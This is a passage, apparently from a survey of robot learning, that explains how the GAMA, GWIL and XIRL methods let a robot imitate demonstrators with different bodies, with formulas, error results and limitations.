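Several early methods relied on paired data, which match each moment of one body's demonstration to a moment of the other's. Such pairs are hard to obtain when one body is slower. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GAMA, a method that needs both bodies to demonstrate the same set of tasks but doesn't need individual moments to be matched.

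GAMA learns a map f from the learner's states to the expert's, and a map g from the expert's actions to the learner's. The learner's policy is then

π_learner(s) = g(π_expert(f(s)))

For example, to control a two-joint arm using a three-joint expert, GAMA uses f to convert the two-joint arm's position into a three-joint position, computes the action the expert would take there, and uses g to convert that action back. Training adjusts f and g so that the resulting actions match the learner's own demonstrations. A discriminator also compares the converted movements with the expert's real ones, which encourages the maps to be consistent with the expert's dynamics. For a new task, GAMA needs only the expert's demonstrations, with no practice by the learner.

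In the simplest tests, Kim and colleagues knew the correct map and could measure the error.

| Pair of bodies | Error of GAMA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two pendulums | 0.057 | 0.72 |
| Pendulum and pole on a cart | 0.178 | 1.62 |
| Arm seen from two viewpoints | 0.092 | 5.12 |

Some demonstrations were up to twice as long as others, so the other methods that needed pairs had to guess them. In a harder test, a two-joint arm learned from a three-joint arm to reach 12 new goals, placed as far as possible from the training goals. The demonstrations converted from the three-joint arm were about as useful as the two-joint arm's own.

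A good map does not always exist, for example when a task needs a joint that the robot lacks. The theory behind GAMA assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, and that merging some states and actions of one body turns its optimal behaviour into that of the other. In practice, Kim and colleagues also found sensible maps for bodies that only roughly met these conditions, such as simulated snakes with three and four links.

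Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, argue that methods requiring common tasks cannot imitate an expert they have never seen before or be used on a new robot. Their method, GWIL, uses geometry instead of a shared space. It needs only one demonstration by an agent with a different body, and no common tasks.

The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* never compares an expert's state directly with a learner's. It compares distances within one recording with distances within the other:

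min over u:  Σ |d_E(x,x′) − d_L(y,y′)|² u(x,y) u(x′,y′)

Here x and x′ are moments of the expert's demonstration, y and y′ are moments of the learner's practice run, and u(x,y) is how strongly x is matched with y. If the expert's moments lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the distance is zero for a learner whose moments lie at 10, 11 and 12, but above zero for a learner at 0, 1 and 3, because no matching reproduces the gaps between the expert's moments. After each practice run, GWIL computes the best matching, penalizes each of the learner's moments for its share of the mismatch, and improves the policy by reinforcement learning.

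Fickinger and colleagues prove that if a distance-preserving transformation turns the expert's whole decision problem into the learner's, this method finds an optimal policy up to such a transformation. The transformation can change which goal the policy reaches. In the corridor with a café and a shop, walking right and walking left are mirror images with the same distances between positions and moves, so a demonstration of walking to the shop fits a walk to the café equally well. The method's distance measure also ignores the order of events.

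The same ambiguity appeared in Fickinger and colleagues' experiments. A simulated walker imitating the "cheetah", a robot with a different body, learned to move forwards in some runs and backwards in others. They suggest running the method several times to find a good policy, but someone then has to recognise it. The method worked as intended in easier cases. A point solved a mirrored maze, and a pole on a cart, whose states and actions have five dimensions, learned to swing up by imitating a pendulum whose states and actions have three.

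GAMA and GWIL produce a policy rather than a reusable reward. GWIL computes rewards, but it recomputes them from the learner's latest run, so they cannot be used by themselves to train another robot.

*XIRL* (2021), by Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, transfers the reward between different bodies. It trains a network to turn camera images into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar stages of a task close together, whichever body is performing it. Training directly compares recordings of different bodies, which helps when they work at very different speeds. The reward is based on the learner's progress through the task, measured in this embedding, so the learner does not have to reproduce the demonstrator's movements.

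The reward learned by *XIRL* also worked for bodies that were absent from training, and it worked significantly better than the other learned rewards in the comparison. As with PEMIRL, an agent with a new body still has to learn a policy by practising with the reward. An embedding like this might provide the common features that ELIRL needs for robots with different sensors. However, it would have to cover many tasks, and *XIRL* trains its reward on demonstrations of a single task.
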